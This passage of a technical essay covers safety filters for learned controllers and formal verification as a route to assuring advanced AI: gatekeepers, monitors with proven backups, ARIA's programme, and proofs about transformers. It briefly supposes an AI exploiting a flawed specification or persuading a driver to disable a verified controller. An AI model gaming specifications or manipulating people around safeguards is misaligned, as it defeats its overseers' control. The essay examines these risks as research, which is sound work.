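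For one network on a set of ten tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 70.5 to 94 per cent, while the success rate fell from 88 to 83 per cent. The override changed 4.9 per cent of decisions. The share of runs that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 percentage points. This does not prove that the arm is safe, because the simulation covers only the next half second and does not show that the arm can recover afterwards.

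The intervention rate is a poor guide to how much the override reduces performance. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) used a filter based on braking distance to steer a simulated vehicle past ten obstacles. When they made the vehicle lighter or gave it stronger acceleration, the filter intervened more often, but the return stayed similar or improved.

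Frequent intervention doesn't ensure safety either. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared filters for cruise controllers, most of which were learned, testing each filter in 2,400 simulated runs. A filter that relied on a single model of the car changed 8.1 per cent of actions and kept 74 per cent of runs safe. One that adjusted its models and safety margin to the car's recent motion changed 6.6 per cent and kept 94 per cent of runs safe.

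### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The fallback's proof depends on the plant model. If the designer assumes braking at 8 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4, a car that starts its emergency stop at 71 metres hits the obstacle at 21 m/s. Stolz and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they weakened the vehicle's brakes or increased its mass without telling the filter. Correcting the filter's model eliminated the collisions, but the filter then intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

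A designer can require each action to be safe under several models. Zhou and colleagues tried this with eight combinations of mass, road slope and actuator strength, and 99 per cent of runs were safe. However, every test used one of those eight combinations, so a real car could do worse.

Jäger and colleagues measured the gap between model and reality on a physical robot. When the simulation used the same equations as the proof, looking one control step ahead kept the robot within a metre of its path in all 4,000 runs, but it did not do so on the real robot. The table combines their circular test drives, during which they injected steering faults.

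| Lookahead | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The model leaves out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A longer lookahead compensates by making the override act earlier, but Jäger and colleagues chose its length by testing rather than by proof. In three runs on an urban track with a lookahead of 0.6 seconds, the override took over from a neural controller trained on human driving about once per run, for roughly a second or less each time. The neural controller therefore lost little control time, but three runs are too few to show how often the override would fail.

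The override also depends on an estimate of the current state. If the distance reading can be 5 metres too high, the car must begin braking 5 metres earlier. Bolla found that when object positions were typically wrong by about 3 millimetres, the safety gain fell by 70 per cent on one set of tasks and 34 per cent on another. Even when the learned controller works directly from camera images, the override needs accurate state estimates.

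A learned safety filter without a proof can make a controller less safe. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), a filter trained only in advance lowered the share of safe runs on a transport task from 58 to 18 per cent, while one that kept adapting during operation raised it to 80 per cent.

### Tasks without a safe default

Many overrides work by stopping the machine. That works for a slow delivery robot, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Phan and colleagues' test systems include an artificial pancreas, which controls a patient's insulin. Switching it off prevents an overdose but lets blood sugar rise, so the patient is safe only for a limited time. For such tasks, the designer has to find a fallback that keeps controlling the system and prove that it works.

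Sometimes no safe action is left by the time the override looks for one. In more than 40 per cent of the cases in Bolla's tests where the proposed movement was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives from the same network was safe either. An override that checks recoverability at every step avoids such states, but this requires computing the recoverable region.

Braking along a planned path can be safe, but *Intervention-Robust VLA* notes that it cannot complete a task when something blocks the path. The filter in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) can redirect a vehicle towards a different goal. It succeeded in 98 or 99 of 100 runs, depending on how far ahead it looked, and had no collisions.

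### Compared with verifying the controller itself

The proof does not involve the learned network, so the network can be any size. Bolla's networks are far larger than any in the 2026 tool competition. Engineers can also retrain the network without repeating the proof, which they would have to do if they verified the controller directly.

But the proof for an override usually shows only that nothing bad happens. A car that stops in front of the obstacle and never moves again satisfies that specification. Direct verification can also prove that the controller finishes its task. The competition's tools, for example, proved that the quadrotor reaches its target altitude. A directly verified controller also needs no extra monitoring during operation. Bolla's override took five to eight seconds to compare alternatives, but the arm needed a decision every quarter of a second. Jäger and colleagues'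 override took 0.03 milliseconds on average because they had computed the recoverable region in advance.

Repairing the controller before deployment, as ReachECO does, avoids run-time interventions but works only for controllers that a tool can analyse. With an override, the designer doesn't have to analyse the learned controller but still has to analyse the plant. If the exact recoverable region is too hard to compute, the designer can use a smaller one from which recovery is certain, but this forbids some safe states. The fallback can also be a small learned controller that a tool has verified, which would enlarge that region if it recovers from more states than a hand-written one.

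## What this evidence says about assuring advanced AI

Some researchers hope to contain far more powerful AI much as an override contains an unverified controller. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that tests alone can't show that they meet them. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

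### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Their proposal has the same parts as a closed-loop proof. A world model takes the place of the plant equations and describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. That evidence can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes reliable as computing time grows.

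Dalrymple and colleagues grade each ingredient. World models range from none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have audited or derived from the laws of physics. The scale for verifiers starts with ad hoc testing and runs to level 10. A formal proof reaches level 9, and level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read.

A world model for a general AI has to include people, whose behaviour no equation predicts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier require safety under all of them. This works like an over-approximated reachable set and has the same weakness. If the model allows any pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment, no verifier can prove that driving past one is safe.

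The guarantee also weakens with time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller proven safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, that bound is 99.5 per cent for the cruise controller's 50 steps but 37 per cent for 10,000 steps.

### Which versions need a verifiable network

Several quite different designs fit this definition, and most of them don't require anyone to verify a neural network.

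| What the proof covers | Must the network be verifiable? | What must be checkable |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own behaviour | Yes | The network and its effects |
| A program extracted from the network, which replaces it | No | The program and its effects |
| Each output, before anyone uses it | No | The output and its effects |
| A monitor with a proven backup | No | The monitor, the backup and the plant |

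Dalrymple and colleagues write that checking the outputs can be enough "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". A gatekeeper, a program that releases an output only after verifying it, suits outputs that aren't needed immediately. One of their examples is an AI that translates software from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to behave like the original and to lack certain kinds of security hole. The verifier can check both requirements without knowing anything about the AI.

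They also suggest that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. The rules let a gatekeeper prove that a move is legal, but proving that the move is good takes far more work.

Most design choices that make a controller easier to verify, such as smoothness and small size, therefore matter only for the first row of the table, or for a learned backup in the last row. A developer who relies on a gatekeeper doesn't have to make the network smaller or smoother, but the gatekeeper still needs a specification and a world model.

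### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's page gives its budget as £59 million. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

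That plan has changed. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal proofs. Dalrymple, the previous director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected AI to gain the necessary skills soon without the programme's help.

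ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical control systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. These projects test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Existing work on physical systems will run to its scheduled end, and the whole programme finishes at the end of 2027.

ARIA's stated reasons for its new focus do not include a failure of proofs about neural controllers. But proofs are also easier under the new focus, because much of the "plant" is now software, which follows exact rules. Ammann cites a precedent, an earlier US military programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a crewed helicopter.

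Physical control remains a longer-term aim. Ammann warns that proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and suggests using learned certificate functions instead. Another option in the thesis is to certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup as one system.

### Why results on controllers may not carry over

The networks in the 2026 tool competition had fewer than a thousand neurons, which is one reason to be cautious about extrapolating from them. Faster tools could reduce that gap in size, but the plant was usually the greater difficulty. For a general AI, the plant is whatever part of the world its outputs can affect, and nobody has equations for that.

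Andrew Dickson makes this argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). One of his examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

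Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and no instrument can measure the state of all of them, which the simulation would need as its starting point.

The first reply to Dickson is that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something narrower, DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. That doesn't require a simulated body, because the machine only has to refuse every sequence on a list, and a verifier can check whether it does. But as with the cruise controller, the specification is provable because it leaves a lot out, and the proof doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.

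In the replies to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who has written with the physicist Max Tegmark on provably safe systems, accepts most of Dickson's specific points but notes that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety is provable. This is the right response to undecidability, and the work on controllers supports it. It doesn't help when nobody can write the specification, which is the subject of another reply. Suppose a program may use the internet, and one of its ordinary requests triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. A rule against affecting anything would make the program useless, but any weaker rule has to describe everything in the outside world that the program might break.

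Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over testing, because outsiders can challenge assumptions that are written down. They also argue that if AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a planner needs to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every output it allows.

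### Parts of a system that can be isolated

The case for applying lessons from controllers to advanced AI is stronger when the AI acts through a narrow component. Some verifiable controllers, such as the repaired docking controllers, lose little return. A component can also have a clear specification even if the system around it doesn't.

For example, a general AI might choose the set speed for a car's cruise controller. If a tool has proved the controller safe for every set speed in a range, the proof holds no matter why the AI chose a particular speed in that range. The proof wouldn't cover the AI persuading the driver to turn the controller off.

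Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification is sometimes easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can formally define what a correct pedestrian detector does with every image, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is much easier to formalise.

Engineers already divide real systems this way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified the networks that interpret sonar images and, separately, aspects of the closed loop. In another project, the developers of a robot arm that grasps space debris checked 20 requirements using proofs and run-time monitors. Tests on real hardware then exposed problems that had not appeared in simulation.

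### Compact proofs about a small transformer

Researchers have also tried to prove things about transformers, the kind of network behind language models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They then used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm inside a trained network, to shorten the proof that the answers are usually right.

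The algorithm was simple. A transformer uses attention to decide how much weight to give each item in its input. These models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and then copied the number that received the most. The table gives the average accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove with each of three kinds of proof.

| Proof | Calculations | Proven accuracy |
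|---|---|---|
| Run all 17 million possible inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Run only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation of the algorithm | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on a theorem that if this type of transformer is right on certain simpler inputs built from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The third proof avoids checking even those simpler inputs by relying on the explanation. Because the explanation is not exact, the proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible.

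The model is the same in every row, so its performance doesn't change, but the shorter proofs guarantee less of that performance. They also have the problem that made the box method's bound grow from 1 to 58. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice.

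These transformers had one layer and lacked several standard parts of a language model. Later work has mostly been about understanding models rather than certifying their safety. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. It also lists follow-ups by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

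### Language models with few connections

A developer can train a network to be easier to explain, instead of trying to explain an ordinary one afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They trained all the models to predict Python code.

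For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit that decides whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark has nine connections. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and one attention head copies the type to the end.

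Reducing the number of nonzero weights while holding the total number of weights fixed made predictions worse and circuits smaller. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed made predictions better and circuits smaller. The capability lost at a given level of sparsity therefore depends on how large a model the developer can train, since a bigger sparse model can match a smaller ordinary one.

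Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Within that range, the approach seems to work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights make sense individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

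A readable circuit can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for. One circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

### Readable circuits and proved circuits

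Gao and colleagues checked their circuits by switching off everything outside a circuit, and found that the model could still do the task. When they switched off the circuit instead, the model could no longer do it. This is good evidence about typical inputs, but it leaves the same gaps as test runs of a controller.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) shows that a simplified account of a model can match every example it was checked against and still fail on others. In one experiment based on the sparse circuits, a short program for choosing quotation marks agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset, but a solver found a three-symbol input on which the two gave different answers. In another, Somani looked for a circuit that chooses closing brackets in a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The first circuit was right on all the prompts used to find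 it but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. A later attempt was wrong on one of 256. Somani got a perfect score on new prompts only with a circuit that used all 144 of the model's attention heads, and so simplified the model little, if at all.

Somani therefore changed the model to make proofs easier and measured the effect on its predictions using perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

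| Version of the model | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 23.0 | |
| Piecewise-linear attention weights | 24.5 | +7% |
| The same, with piecewise-linear neurons | 24.5 | +6% |
| The same, with normalisation removed | 24.7 | +7% |
| The same, with two attention heads replaced by programs | 25.6 | +11% |
| A more verifiable kind of normalisation only | 27.6 | +20% |

Normalisation rescales the values inside the model, usually with a division that solvers handle badly. Replacing it from the start was much more damaging than training with it and removing it afterwards. The versions without normalisation had 5,000 extra training steps, so the damage may be greater than the table shows.

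With the 11 per cent increase, Somani obtained a proof about one small decision. For each of 1,280 listed prompts, the circuit chooses the correct quotation mark, and no change of up to 0.01 in its final internal values alters the choice. The check took 67 seconds. The proof doesn't cover other prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. The rest of the model can also do the task without the two programs. With both switched off, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

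So a readable circuit may have no proof. Running all 17 million inputs through Gross and colleagues' transformer, on the other hand, proves its accuracy without explaining anything. For assurance, the proof rules out exceptions, while reading the circuit helps people notice when they are proving the wrong thing. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to connect the two by taking an observation about where a pretrained transformer directs its attention on one input and certifying it for all inputs within a set distance of that input. This goes further than observation alone, but certifying where a model directs its attention is still far from certifying anything about harm.

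### What AI-written proofs change

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic, no matter who wrote it. Omohundro therefore recommends asking an untrusted AI for a design together with a proof, and using the design only if the checker accepts the proof. In 2024 he reported predictions that AI would match human PhDs at proving theorems by 2026. By late 2026, AI had gone further and written machine-checked proofs of open research problems.

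AI should help find certificate functions, because it can try thousands of candidates for a Lyapunov function and only one has to work. Ammann expects AI to do the hard searching while the trusted checker stays small. But checking can be slow. The six-state quadrotor's certificate took more than two days to verify. An AI might find a shorter argument, if one exists.

AI can also write a conventional controller that is much easier to verify than the AI itself. A braking rule or a small decision tree takes a few lines of code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted a network's algorithm for adding numbers and rewrote it in Python. He and his colleagues then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. He calls this a toy example. The approach is harder to apply to recognising pedestrians, because nobody knows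 a short program that does it well.

If AI can do design work with little human effort, it may recover some of the capability that controllers now lose when they are made verifiable, because it could try far more trees, lattices and training methods than a research team can. It couldn't recover losses that follow from a theorem. For example, a controller whose Lipschitz constant is too low for an unstable plant can never stabilise it.

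A proof also doesn't show that the specification captures what people want. An AI told to find the simplest provable cruise controller might well return the one that ignores the car ahead. The proof would be correct because the specification covers only five seconds, and the car would crash soon afterwards. Dalrymple says in ARIA's 2025 interview that a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This stops an AI from succeeding with a controller that meets the specification only in the tested cases, but it doesn't correct a flawed specification.

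AI can help there too, for instance by drafting specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree. But people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and measurements have to confirm the world model. A proof checker wouldn't have detected the missing friction in Tran and colleagues' cruise-control model. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of ARIA's programme aims to help people audit them. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would get better at proving but argued that modelling and specification were harder, and progress since then hasn't undermined that argument.

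### Whether competition favours verifiable designs

Developers who compete on capability have a reason to avoid any design that lowers it. Manganaris and colleagues cite the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods able to make good use of more data and computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. By that lesson, sparse models and small decision trees will tend to perform worse. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that doing this instead of building generally capable AI is uncompetitive.

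Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a costly safety measure, or "safety tax", tempts developers to cut corners. They argue that formal methods could reduce this tax over time, because developers can reuse specifications and tools for each new system. Reuse could lower engineering costs, but it would not restore lost capability. A model with 11 per cent higher perplexity makes worse predictions on average, for as long as it is in use.

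Competition is therefore likely to favour verifying outputs over redesigning networks. A gatekeeper leaves the model as capable as before, and customers may pay extra for software with a proof of security. Proof checking also gives AI companies reliable feedback for training, and ARIA hopes they will use its open-source tools for this. But a gatekeeper takes time and rejects useful outputs that lack a proof, so a rival without one can offer more. For tasks with no agreed specification, such as giving advice, a gatekeeper may have nothing to check outputs against.

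Regulation could change the incentives. Tegmark proposes making it illegal to release artificial general intelligence (AGI) without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. A country that did this alone might lose business to others, and ARIA considers timely international agreement unlikely in its revised plan. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs could make agreement easier, because rival states could check a certificate without trusting each other. Dickson replies that a certificate describes a system on paper, and that the other side would need continuous inspections, with access to hardware and code, to know that the running machine is the same one. He doubts AI companies would allow this.
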